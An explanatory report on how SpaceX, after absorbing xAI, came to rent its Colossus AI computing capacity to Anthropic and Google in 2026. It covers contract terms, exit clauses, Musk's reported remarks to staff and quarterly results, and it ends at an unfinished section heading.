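# SpaceX's Move from Building Frontier AI Models to Renting Computing Power to Rivals

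## What did SpaceX build before it began renting to rivals?

SpaceX is an American company that Elon Musk founded in 2002 to launch rockets. It also sells Starlink satellite internet access and, since February 2026, develops artificial intelligence. Its AI model, Grok, competes with Claude, from the AI company Anthropic, and with Google's Gemini. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic a large share of the computing capacity it had built for Grok, and it also signed a deal with Google. In November journalists reported that Musk had told staff the company was falling behind in AI, and that renting out computing power paid better than building its own products.

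By the spring of 2026, SpaceX owned an enormous amount of computing capacity, but its AI business earned far too little to pay for it. Both go back to decisions Musk made at another company, xAI, before SpaceX had an AI business.

### xAI and the Colossus data centres

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers. He had also helped found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which he left in 2018. xAI aimed to be a frontier developer, a company whose models are at or near the best available, and it released the first version of Grok in November 2023.

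Building such a model takes graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed these chips to draw images on screens, but GPUs can do many simple calculations at once, and AI models consist almost entirely of such calculations. During training, which builds the model, tens of thousands of GPUs wired together to work as one machine repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model to answer users, and it takes more computing as the number of users and the length of each task grow. The same GPUs can do both jobs for any company's model, so a hall of chips bought to train Grok can serve Claude's customers instead. People in the industry call this computing capacity "compute".

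xAI chose to build its own. Musk had been hearing estimates of 18 to 24 months for a new data centre, so the company looked for an empty building and in March 2024 settled on a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company put the time it took to bring the first cluster of this site, Colossus, online at 122 days. Colossus started up in 2024 with 100,000 GPUs from the chip designer Nvidia, and xAI doubled the number about three months later.

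Electricity was the harder problem. The factory's grid connection could deliver 8 megawatts, and Colossus needed about 150, so xAI ran methane gas turbines on site until the utility upgraded the line. Such shortages are the main reason the industry measures data centres by power. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. At Colossus, 150 megawatts for 100,000 chips comes to about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking. A chip count combines old and new models, while the power supply sets a firm limit on what a site can run. Power is still an imperfect measure because newer chips do more work per watt, so a gigawatt installed in 2026 provides more computing power than one installed in 2024.

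In March 2025 xAI bought a much larger property in Memphis for a second site, Colossus II, which has since expanded across the state line into Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX says its first cluster took 91 days to build, and cites an industry benchmark of roughly two years for a 100-megawatt data centre.

That comparison somewhat favors SpaceX. The benchmark is for construction on empty land, whereas Colossus went into an existing factory, and both of SpaceX's figures stop at the first cluster, when much of the site was still unbuilt. On-site power generation also avoided a long wait for the grid, but it led to a lawsuit in April 2026, in which the NAACP and other civil rights groups alleged that Colossus II was operating without the federal air permits it needed. Capacity still grew very fast. SpaceX reported 0.3 gigawatts for 2024, 0.8 for 2025 and about 1 gigawatt by the end of March 2026.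 By the middle of the year, according to SiliconANGLE, it had reached 1.4 gigawatts.

### Two mergers and several names

On March 28, 2025, xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also controlled. The all-stock deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after its debts. X gave Grok an audience and a supply of new text; SpaceX later counted about 350 million posts a day across X and Grok. The merger also put an advertising business and an AI laboratory in the same set of accounts. They are still reported together, so part of SpaceX's "AI revenue" comes from advertisements on X.

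SpaceX then bought xAI on February 2, 2026, again in shares, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. It did so partly because it wants to put AI chips on satellites, where sunlight is nearly constant and there is no wait for a grid connection. It hopes to begin as early as 2028. All the computing power it has rented to other AI companies so far is on the ground.

Because Musk controlled all the companies involved, SpaceX restated its past accounts as though it had owned xAI and X throughout. The accounts therefore include AI results for 2025, although SpaceX owned no AI company that year.

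In May 2026 Musk said that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company, and in July it became SpaceXAI. In October President Donald Trump called for people to say "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, and Musk agreed to change the name again, to SpaceXSI, according to Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026). EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) notes that SpaceX's third-quarter filing also gives Super Intelligence as the new name of its Artificial Intelligence segment (a part of a company that reports its own results). The segment covers the same business as before, except that since August 2026 it has also included Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI, which SpaceX bought for $60 billion.

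### What SpaceX promised investors

On May 20, 2026, SpaceX filed its prospectus, the document an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. It listed on the stock market on June 12, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). The offering valued the company at about $1.77 trillion and was the largest on record at the time.

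SpaceX, a rocket company, described itself to investors mostly as an AI company. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* found that AI terms made up 47% of the segment-specific language in the prospectus. Seven of the 12 growth strategies concerned AI. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) had already reported, from a draft, that SpaceX put its total addressable market at up to $28.5 trillion. A total addressable market is the most revenue a company could conceivably earn from the customers it hopes to reach, not a forecast. SpaceX warned that its estimates might prove wrong.

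Of the $28.5 trillion, SpaceX assigned $26.5 trillion to AI, or 93%. The breakdown in SpaceX's amended prospectus is more revealing than the total:

| Part of the claimed AI market | Estimated size | Share of the AI total |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise applications | $22.7 trillion | 86% |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | 9% |
| Consumer subscriptions | $760 billion | 3% |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion | 2% |

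Less than a tenth of the AI opportunity that SpaceX described was in infrastructure, the category that best fits renting out data centres. Nearly all the rest depended on selling software and services built on AI, and SpaceX's model for that was Grok.

Computing power was central to SpaceX's argument, as the means to a better model. AI companies measure their output in tokens, the small units of text or images that a model processes and produces. SpaceX argued that a company that owns its data centres can produce tokens more cheaply, and can therefore train more often, build larger models and let them reason longer on each question. These improvements would attract more users, which would add to the company's advantage. SpaceX therefore expected the winners to be companies that closely integrated their own models with their own machines. It wrote that the future of AI "will be determined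 by the control of the physical stack", by which it meant chips, buildings and power.

In the same prospectus, SpaceX told investors that it could use its computing capacity for its own products, such as Grok 5, then in training at Colossus II, and rent some of it to outside customers. Its example was Anthropic, which had agreed that month to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at both Colossus sites. SpaceX presented the deal as a way to earn money from unused machines, which it could take back if it needed them for its own projects.

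These two accounts are in some tension. If owning compute makes a model win, renting it to a competitor helps the competitor win. The tension is smaller if the capacity was unused, but then it is unclear why a company racing to improve Grok had so much to spare.

In a compute rental, the customer pays a fixed fee for reserved AI computing capacity. SpaceX calls this a cloud services agreement in its filings. The chips stay in the owner's building and on the owner's books, and the customer runs its own software on them. Anthropic, for instance, keeps all rights to its models and data. Companies that mainly rent out AI chips are called neoclouds, and CoreWeave is the best known. SpaceX is an unusual provider because it has a leading model of its own to promote, which a neocloud normally does not.

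### The accounts before the rentals

In 2025 the AI segment brought in $3.2 billion, or 17% of SpaceX's revenue. It spent $12.7 billion on long-lasting assets, mainly data centres and the chips inside them, which made up 61% of the company's capital expenditure.

That $12.7 billion counts as a cost gradually, because accountants spread the price of a long-lived asset over the years they expect it to be useful. The yearly charge is called depreciation. If a company buys $10 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, it might record a cost of $2 billion in each of those years. Spending on data centres therefore takes years to show up fully in reported profit, and it keeps reducing profit after construction stops.

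Operating income is what remains of revenue after the costs of running the business, depreciation included, but before interest and tax. When the result is negative it is an operating loss, and the AI segment had one every year. The figures that SpaceX gave in the prospectus, in billions of dollars, show how quickly the bills grew:

| Period | Capital expenditure | Depreciation and amortisation | Operating loss | Capacity (gigawatts) |
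|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 2025 | 12.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| January to March 2026 | 7.7 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

(Amortisation is the equivalent of depreciation for assets that are not physical, such as software or brands. The large loss in 2023 came almost entirely from a write-down of $3.8 billion, so the trend really begins in 2024.)

SpaceX's Connectivity segment, which includes Starlink, had operating income of $4.4 billion in 2025, not enough to cover the AI segment's $6.4 billion loss. SpaceX as a whole had an operating loss of $2.6 billion that year.

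The first quarter of 2026 is a useful baseline because it was the last one unaffected by the Anthropic agreements. The AI segment's revenue that quarter was $818 million, a run rate of about $3.3 billion a year, which was hardly more than its revenue for the whole of 2025. Depreciation and amortisation ran at about $6 billion a year, nearly double the segment's revenue even before costs such as engineers' salaries and electricity, and the company was adding new data centres faster than ever.

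SpaceX told investors to expect "a multi-year investment horizon" before its new data centres brought the AI segment a lasting profit, even excluding depreciation. The Anthropic agreements, at their full rate of $15 billion a year, were worth more than four times the segment's existing revenue.

### Main events, May to November 2026

- **May 6:** News emerges that Anthropic will rent all the capacity of the first Colossus data centre.
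- **May 20:** SpaceX files its prospectus, which includes the main terms of the Anthropic agreements.
- **June 12:** SpaceX lists on the stock market.
- **June 16:** SpaceX announces that it will buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares.
- **July:** SpaceX releases Grok 4.5, and xAI becomes SpaceXAI.
- **August 4:** SpaceX reports its first quarterly results as a public company, with both Anthropic and Google now signed as customers.
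- **August 14:** SpaceX completes the purchase of Cursor.
- **October 4:** Musk says that SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI.
- **October 20:** SpaceX reports its first quarterly operating profit as a public company, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*.
- **November:** Journalists report Musk's remarks to staff about falling behind in AI and about the returns from renting.

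## What did Musk tell SpaceX staff, and how well is it documented?

Nearly everything known about Musk's remarks on falling behind in AI and renting out computing power comes from one *New York Times* article published on November 23, 2026. Other outlets repeated the story within days without independently confirming it. They differ in what they quote and whom they credit, so comparing them helps separate Musk's own words from paraphrase.

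The fullest of these accounts, *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (凤凰网, 2026), is in Chinese. The news portal, known in English as Ifeng, took it from the technology site IT Home. *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026) has the longest quotation in English, and *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) is more specific about the Times's sources. *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) is further from the original and credits another outlet, Business AM. It mistakenly refers to SpaceX closing an "AI tutoring programme" in September, whereas the other accounts describe AI companions, animated characters that users could talk to.

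The remarks vary a good deal in how well they are documented:

| Reported remark or action | Date | Kind of evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk names the engineers' chat "Sell compute because we can't compete" | August | Internal messages that the Times saw | Strong |
| Only "revenue per GPU, not benchmarks" matters | August | Exact quotation | Fairly strong |
| Wasting GPUs betrays the team and could cost people their jobs | August | Probably written | Fairly strong |
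| Engineers must justify their GPUs every week | After the June stock listing | Unnamed people | Moderate |
| Mike Nicolls, president of the AI unit, disbands a team to fit business priorities | November | Internal memo | Strong |
| SpaceX is falling behind in AI | Reported as recent | Paraphrase, but other evidence agrees | Strong in substance |
| Renting pays better than building its own products | Reported as recent | Paraphrase, possibly an inference | Weak |

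### The written messages

The chat had hundreds of members, all engineers in SpaceX's AI division. According to 凤凰网, the Times saw internal messages showing that Musk changed the chat's name in August, which is good evidence for both the wording and the month. He changed it only briefly, a detail missing from headlines such as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026).

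In another August message, quoted by Ehsan, Musk told engineers that "the only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks". Revenue per GPU is income divided by the number of chips used to earn it, and benchmarks are standard tests for comparing models. Musk added that a company that cannot pay for its GPUs will either "go bankrupt" or "become a computer rental company", and he ended by telling the engineers to "move the needle on revenue".

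The sourcing here is slightly less certain than for the chat name. The wording is exact enough to have come from a text, but Faisal attributes the substance to three people familiar with the matter.

In this message, Musk was telling engineers to make SpaceX's own AI earn more. He was not recommending renting. He put becoming a rental company alongside bankruptcy, as something that happens to AI developers whose products do not earn enough. Ehsan concludes that renting is the better choice by Musk's measure until Grok closes the gap with its rivals. That may well be right, but Musk does not say so in the quoted message.

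Musk also warned that anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was behind could lose their job, and called such waste a betrayal of the team. This warning was probably in writing too, because 凤凰网 reports it directly after the chat name, in the passage about the messages the Times saw.

The only document from November is the memo by Nicolls. In it, Nicolls announced the end of the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, which generates images and video, and explained that SpaceX was aligning its structure and resources with its main business priorities. The memo is solid evidence that the company was moving resources, but as reported it mentions neither rivals nor rentals, so it cannot confirm what Musk reportedly said about either.

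### What unnamed people said

The two claims in most of the headlines, that SpaceX is falling behind and that renting pays better, are both paraphrases.

The first claim hardly depends on the Times's sources. According to 凤凰网, Nicolls said several times at a November staff meeting that SpaceX trailed Anthropic, and Musk had shared figures in the engineers' chat that showed the same thing. A separate report from August describes a similar message on a different occasion. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) relays that report, an article in the technology news site The Information that cited five anonymous insiders. They described a meeting around August 15, just after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, at which Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind".

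The claim about renting is less well documented. Faisal reports that Musk explicitly told employees that renting is a better business than building Grok. Ehsan presents it as a consequence of falling behind, and Kitson writes only that Musk's concern about the lag "suggests" that renting is more lucrative. Musk may have said it explicitly, or journalists may have inferred it from his messages and the known rental income. The person who makes the comparison under his own name is an outsider, Nicolas Owens of Morningstar, who told the Times that SpaceX was earning far more from rentals than from Grok.

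A more specific claim is that Musk required some engineers to report in the group chat each week on why they needed their expensive GPUs. People familiar with the matter also described weekly meetings on the same subject, at which he took a growing interest in how to charge users of Grok and other products. They said this scrutiny increased as SpaceX became a public company. Many employees could contradict these claims if they were false, which makes them more credible than an account of a private conversation would be.

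The Times's sources also said that executives suggested renting out computing power in 2025, when xAI was using less than half of the first Colossus site's capacity, and that Musk refused. They said he changed his mind in April 2026, after Anthropic asked. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* also describes an "initial reluctance", followed by talks over the summer about leasing capacity to Microsoft.

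The story broke in November, but its most quotable lines came from messages sent in August. When Musk renamed the chat, SpaceX had not yet reported its first operating profit as a public company. The messages therefore cannot be a reaction to how well the rentals did in the autumn, and they are poor evidence of what Musk thought by late November.

### An admission, a taunt or a warning?

Taken literally, the chat name is Musk's own explanation for his decision to rent out SpaceX's chips. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026) treats it as an admission that SpaceX cannot compete. Two facts support that reading. Musk was writing for employees, who already knew how Grok was doing, and he had made similar concessions in public. In March he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around". Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*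 that Musk said on July 9 he had been "clearly wrong" about Anthropic, and that no other company had released a model as good as its Mythos and Fable.

But SpaceX could be behind and still able to compete, and Musk's other actions that August do not look like giving up. SpaceX had just completed a $60 billion purchase meant to improve its position in AI coding, and it would be odd to spend that much if he thought the company could not catch up. The Information reported that Musk said at the Cursor meeting that Grok desperately needed to catch up and that SpaceX had to build very advanced AI before other companies did.

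The name could also be a taunt. The chat's members were responsible for making Grok competitive, and Musk was telling them all that they had failed. He had resisted renting, so it makes sense that he would present it as an embarrassment. The name's short life fits too, since a joke at the team's expense doesn't need to stay up as long as a statement of policy. Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff that he "wasn't used to losing", and the chat name shows some of the same irritation. But the name is only six words long, so its tone is hard to judge.

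A third reading is that Musk was warning his engineers about what would happen to their chips. *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) leads with this reading, under a headline that calls wasting GPUs a firing offense because rivals are paying billions for the same capacity. Before May, a weak experiment that tied up a thousand GPUs was using machines that might otherwise have stood idle. Once outside customers were paying, the same experiment could have a visible price. Kitson similarly interprets the pressure over revenue per GPU as an effort to keep the company out of financial trouble.

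The warning is the best supported of the three readings because it explains the surrounding messages as well as the name. The threat of dismissal, the weekly justifications and the line about bankruptcy all push engineers to earn more from the chips or lose them. The warning also contains an admission, since the threat would make little sense if Musk thought Grok was already using its chips well. He may have enjoyed the insult too. He could have meant all of this without having decided to stop competing.

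### What Musk said in public

On November 18, five days before the article appeared, Musk spoke at DealBook, a conference run by the Times. He described renting out computing power as a growing business and said Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts of capacity. By Faisal's estimate, that is more than four times the capacity SpaceX was operating in late October.

Reports differ on how firm this was. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) quotes Musk as saying only that Anthropic "could" seek the extra capacity. *Musk* (2026), from the Serbian news site Naslovi.net, has him saying that Anthropic had indicated it would want that amount in its most likely scenario. In both versions, Musk is describing a customer's plans and has an obvious interest in making demand look strong. According to Naslovi.net, there were reports the week before that Anthropic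 executives had told analysts they would not extend the agreement beyond the second quarter of 2027. Musk responded that SpaceX would gladly take the computing power back, but predicted that the opposite would happen.

That response is hard to reconcile with the August message. If revenue per GPU is all that matters, SpaceX should be glad to lose a paying customer only if it can earn more from the chips itself or find another customer who will pay more. Perhaps Musk thought it could by November. He may also value a better Grok for reasons other than current revenue, or he may have been bargaining, since a supplier has good reason to sound unconcerned when a customer is threatening to leave.

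Also on November 18, Musk said that SpaceX's outlook assumed no sales of computing capacity to OpenAI (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Outlook Assumes No Future Compute Sales to OpenAI, Musk Says*, 2026). By then he was openly discussing rentals to individual customers.

Musk's public emphasis on how much other companies wanted SpaceX's chips is mostly compatible with his private complaints about how little his own teams earned with the chips they used. The lag behind Anthropic was already publicly known after July. The Times article newly reported how Musk was managing his engineers and how bluntly he had connected their results to the rentals.

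### Responses and later news

SpaceX did not comment on the article, according to Ehsan, and by early December neither the company nor Musk appears to have disputed it publicly. The lack of a denial is weak evidence that the article is accurate, because companies often ignore reports based on leaks, whether or not they are true.

SpaceX's shares rose 4.35% on the day of the report. Ehsan warns against reading much into the rise, because the whole market was up and the investment bank Jefferies had just recommended the stock.

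Musk meanwhile kept advertising the demand for his data centres. *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power* (Popa, 2026) reported on November 29 his claim that Google wanted to rent capacity beyond the 110,000 Nvidia GPUs in its existing deal.

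## What have Anthropic and Google agreed to pay, and when can they leave?

From December 2026, Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power. Google's fee is $920 million a month. Both agreements run into 2029, and if both customers stay to the end, together they could pay about $150 billion. But from early 2027, either customer can leave with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX can end the agreements in the same way.

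| | Anthropic, June terms | Anthropic, October terms | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion | $920 million |
| Full fee starts | July 2026 | December 2026 (expected) | October 2026 |
| Nvidia GPUs | About 325,000 | Unknown | About 110,000 |
| Latest end date | May 2029 | 2029, month unknown | June 2029 |
| Most the customer could pay | About $44 billion | $120.5 billion | About $30 billion |
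| First chance to give notice | August 2026 | January and March 2027 | January 2027 |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 | About April 1, 2027 |

SpaceX described the original Anthropic terms in its prospectus, and Anthropic described the amended terms in October, when it filed to sell its own shares. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the documents in *Anthropic and SpaceX* and found that SpaceX had not named Anthropic in any filing since June.

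SpaceX did not file the Anthropic agreements themselves, so outsiders have only these summaries. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, asked about the omission on May 29. Companies generally have to publish an ordinary business contract if their business depends substantially on it. SpaceX replied that it did not depend on Anthropic. It said it could easily rent the chips to someone else, and it cited the clause that makes this income uncertain, which lets either side leave on 90 days' notice without penalty.

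### How the Anthropic deal grew

Anthropic announced the first agreement on May 6 without giving a price. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) dates the signing to May 3. Anthropic took all of the first Colossus site, with more than 220,000 GPUs and over 300 megawatts of power. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that these were a mix of Nvidia's H100, H200 and newer GB200 chips, and that Anthropic planned to add more GB200s at Colossus II during June. When SpaceX amended its prospectus at the start of June, it counted about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites.

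Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion. The 35 months at the full rate come to $43.75 billion, and SpaceX has not disclosed what it charged for the first two months.

By the end of September, the most Anthropic could pay had nearly doubled to $84.5 billion, according to documents seen by Reuters and described in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Less than a month later, it was $120.5 billion. Anthropic explained in its October 26 filing that it had signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX since May. It expected SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December, when the fee would be about two and a half times the June rate. 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议*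 (2026) reported the same terms from a filing in November.

The $120.5 billion is a ceiling, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) points out, and it is higher than the monthly fees seem to require. The 30 months from December 2026 through May 2029 cost $93 billion at $3.1 billion each. Even if Anthropic had paid the full new fee from the start, the seven months before December would add only $21.7 billion, bringing the total to $114.7 billion. Either the agreements now run past May 2029, or the ceiling allows for spending that may never happen. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that payments would reach the ceiling between late July and early December 2029.

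### The Google deal

Google signed on June 5, a week before SpaceX listed on the stock market. Google gets about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to SpaceX's filing as quoted in Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026). It pays a reduced rate while SpaceX brings the chips online, then $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029. The full-rate months add up to $30.4 billion, consistent with Bloomberg's headline, *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026).

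Some reports give different numbers for the same deal, apparently mostly because of currency conversion. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) gives the total in Singapore dollars. The monthly fee of about $800 million in some reports is probably a euro amount mislabeled as dollars, since $920 million is €800 million at $1.15 to the euro.

SpaceX had until September 30, plus a month's grace, to provide Google with the agreed number of GPUs. If it still fell short after that, Google could cancel immediately or keep the GPUs already delivered and pay proportionally less, according to Virginia Business.

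This protection mattered because SpaceX probably did not have the chips running in June. Cape Fear Advisors argued in July that a company with 110,000 GPUs ready to rent would have charged the full fee immediately, since waiting until October gave up about $2.76 billion over three months. The inference is reasonable, but a customer may also need time to move its software onto so many machines.

SpaceX appears to have delivered the first batch of capacity to Google. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) both reported in the autumn that Google was paying the full $920 million. They may have been repeating the contract price, but Musk claimed in November that Google wanted even more capacity, which would be strange if SpaceX had failed to provide the first batch.

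### How the fees and exit clauses work

Under both deals, SpaceX brings the chips online in stages and charges a reduced fee until the customer has them all. It has not published the reduced rate for either customer. Anthropic's third-quarter payments can be roughly estimated from its share of SpaceX's revenue. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed "Customer B" that supplied 34.5% of that revenue. Cape Fear Advisors puts the payments at about $1.68 billion a month, between the June and October fees, as one would expect with part of the extra capacity in use.

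Neither side can cancel during an initial period that includes these early months. Google's initial period lasts until December 31, 2026. Anthropic's was originally three months, but it now has a different period under each agreement, with one ending in January 2027 and another in March.

After the initial period, either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. If Google gave notice on January 1, 2027, it would have to keep paying until about April 1. By then it would have paid the full monthly fee for six of a possible 33 months.

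Anthropic could end one of its agreements in early April 2027 at the earliest and the other in late May, or a few weeks later if the initial periods run to the end of their months. These dates fall in the second quarter of 2027, which helps explain the reports in November that Anthropic did not plan to extend beyond that quarter.

Under the June terms, Anthropic could have left by early November 2026. Both sides have since given up some of their freedom to leave, so Anthropic can count on most of the capacity, and SpaceX on the fees, until at least the spring. From then on, SpaceX could take back the chips with three months' notice, and Anthropic would have to replace hundreds of thousands of them.

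### Was it really a 180-day lease?

SpaceX's prospectus, published on May 20, showed Anthropic's payments running through May 2029. On May 28, Musk described the deal on X as a "180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". He wrote that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years, and that SpaceX had proposed the short term because it might need the computing power back if supplies became very tight.

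The first version of the prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), allowed either party to cancel on 90 days' notice and mentioned no minimum period. Four days after Musk's post, SpaceX filed an amended version that added an initial three-month period before the 90 days' notice, as Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reported.

Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk was right about the shortest time the deal could last. 董 also describes an initial six-month commitment in *合计700亿美元！SpaceX先后与Anthropic和谷歌签下大单，“算力租赁”ARR高达260亿美元*. The only discrepancy is the word "thereafter," which, read literally, puts the 90 days' notice after the 180-day lease and would make the minimum about nine months. The prospectus is more reliable on this point because SpaceX can be held legally liable for mistakes in it.

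The 2029 date in most headlines was also accurate, since the deal would end then if nobody cancelled. Musk instead gave investors the deal's minimum length.

### How much of the money is certain?

As of June, the two contracts totaled about $75 billion. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the customers were firmly committed to at most about $9 billion: six months of Google's fee ($5.5 billion) and three months of Anthropic's ($3.8 billion).

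The Anthropic part is too low because it includes the notice period but not the three months before it. Six months at the full rate would be $7.5 billion, but the discount in May and June makes the true figure somewhat lower. With that correction, the firm commitment was up to $13 billion, or about 17% of the headline total.

SpaceX's own accounts support a figure of about this size. In August the company reported $14.1 billion in contracted sales from cloud agreements it had signed in the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE. Fortune (2026) also described this as $14.1 billion in new agreements, but did not mention that earlier headlines had put the same contracts at five times that amount. The figures probably differ because accounting rules generally exclude periods that a customer can cancel without a penalty. Google's reduced fees before October could explain why SpaceX's figure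 is slightly above $13 billion.

Anthropic's larger deal raised the firm commitment, but it raised the optional part much more. Anthropic has not disclosed how the $3.1 billion a month is divided between its agreements, so it is only possible to give a range for what it must pay from December onward:

- If nearly all of the fee belongs to the agreement it can leave first, Anthropic is committed to about four months, or $12 billion.
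- If nearly all of it belongs to the other agreement, and the initial period lasts until the end of March, it is committed to seven months, or about $22 billion.

Google's commitment from December adds four months, or $3.7 billion. At least $99 billion of Anthropic's ceiling could still be due from December, so Anthropic can avoid paying more than three quarters of the ceiling by leaving the agreement.

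Anthropic may well choose to stay. Under the original terms it could have given notice from August, but it rented far more computing power instead. Its decision will depend on what it needs in 2027 and what else it can rent by then, neither of which SpaceX controls.

### What does Google pay per chip?

Google's contract works out to about $8,360 a month for each GPU ($920 million divided by 110,000). That is about $11.50 an hour, based on roughly 730 hours in a month.

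Besides GPUs, the fee covers CPUs (the general-purpose processors that prepare data and coordinate the work), memory and other components. Since everything runs in SpaceX's data centres, it presumably also covers the building, electricity and cooling. Because the fee is fixed, each hour a GPU was in use would cost Google about $16 if it kept its GPUs busy 70% of the time.

The same calculation for Anthropic's June terms gives about $3,850 a month, or $5.30 an hour, less than half Google's price. SpaceX may have been able to charge more by June. Its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said in August that the economics were becoming more favourable with each agreement. The chips may also differ. Many of Anthropic's were older H100s and H200s, while SpaceX described Google's only as Nvidia GPUs. If Google is getting newer ones that do several times as much work, it may be paying less for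 the same amount of computing.

It is impossible to tell whether Anthropic's price per chip has gone up, down or stayed the same under its current terms without knowing how many chips SpaceX has agreed to provide, and which models. Dividing the new $3.1 billion monthly fee by the old 325,000 GPUs gives about $13 an hour per GPU, but that ignores the extra capacity Anthropic is getting for the extra money. The additional $1.85 billion a month would pay for about 220,000 GPUs at Google's price, or 480,000 at Anthropic's old one.

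### Who else rents from SpaceX?

Anthropic and Google are by far the largest known customers. On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) disclosed a further $6.7 billion of cloud contracts, signed in July, but did not name the customer. The contracts cover six months, begin to ramp up in October, and average about $1.1 billion a month.

The $6.7 billion may be part of Anthropic's expansion, or it may come from Google, rather than from a third large customer. The six months starting in October end in March 2027, the same month as one of Anthropic's no-cancellation periods. Adding the $6.7 billion to the Anthropic and Google totals could therefore count the same money twice.

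Cursor was a customer before SpaceX bought it. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with GPUs and work with it on improving Grok, and obtained an option to buy the company. If SpaceX had given up the option, it would have owed Cursor an $8.5 billion fee under the compute agreement, plus a $1.5 billion termination fee. Since the purchase, Cursor's use of the chips has been internal to SpaceX.

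Reflection AI, an American start-up that develops openly available models, is reportedly a smaller customer. SpaceX has also reportedly held talks with the Pentagon, but these, like the summer's discussions with Microsoft, have not yet produced revenue.

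## How much does SpaceX earn from rentals, and how much from Grok?

SpaceX earned about $6 billion from renting out computing power in the third quarter of 2026, while Grok probably earned no more than a tenth of that. Both figures are estimates because SpaceX does not report either separately, but its accounts limit how far off they can be. Rentals did not bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue in any quarter up to September, though news coverage often claims they already do. Nobody outside the company can tell how much profit the rentals make.

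### The 2026 results so far

All figures are in billions of dollars, and the AI columns refer to the segment that SpaceX now calls Super Intelligence.

| Quarter of 2026 | AI revenue | AI operating income | Company revenue | Company operating income | AI share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.82 | −2.47 | 4.69 | −1.94 | 17% |
| Second | 2.56 | −1.26 | 7.81 | −0.14 | 33% |
| Third | 7.56 | 0.43 | 14.58 | 2.79 | 52% |

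The AI loss for the first quarter comes from Fortune's *SpaceX revenue surges 92% to $7.8 billion* (2026). The company totals for that quarter come from *Financial Review* (2026), an unofficial compilation of figures from the prospectus. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) notes that the third-quarter figures are unaudited, which is normal for a quarterly report.

SpaceX's revenue tripled in six months, and the AI segment accounted for about two thirds of the increase. In the second quarter, nearly all of the segment's growth came from rentals. The segment's revenue rose by about $1.74 billion, and SiliconANGLE reports that the new cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion. The third quarter is harder to break down because Google's chips were coming online and SpaceX bought Cursor halfway through the quarter.

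AI contributed much less to profit. Connectivity, the segment that includes Starlink, earned $2.37 billion of the company's $2.79 billion in third-quarter operating income. The AI segment earned $431 million, and the rocket business roughly broke even. But the AI segment had lost $1.26 billion the quarter before, so its move from loss to profit accounts for more than half of the improvement in the company's operating income.

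SpaceX also reported net income of $4.4 billion for the quarter, according to Gerut. That is well above its operating income, so much of it came from outside the company's operations, which makes net income a poor guide to how the rentals are doing.

### What is in the AI segment?
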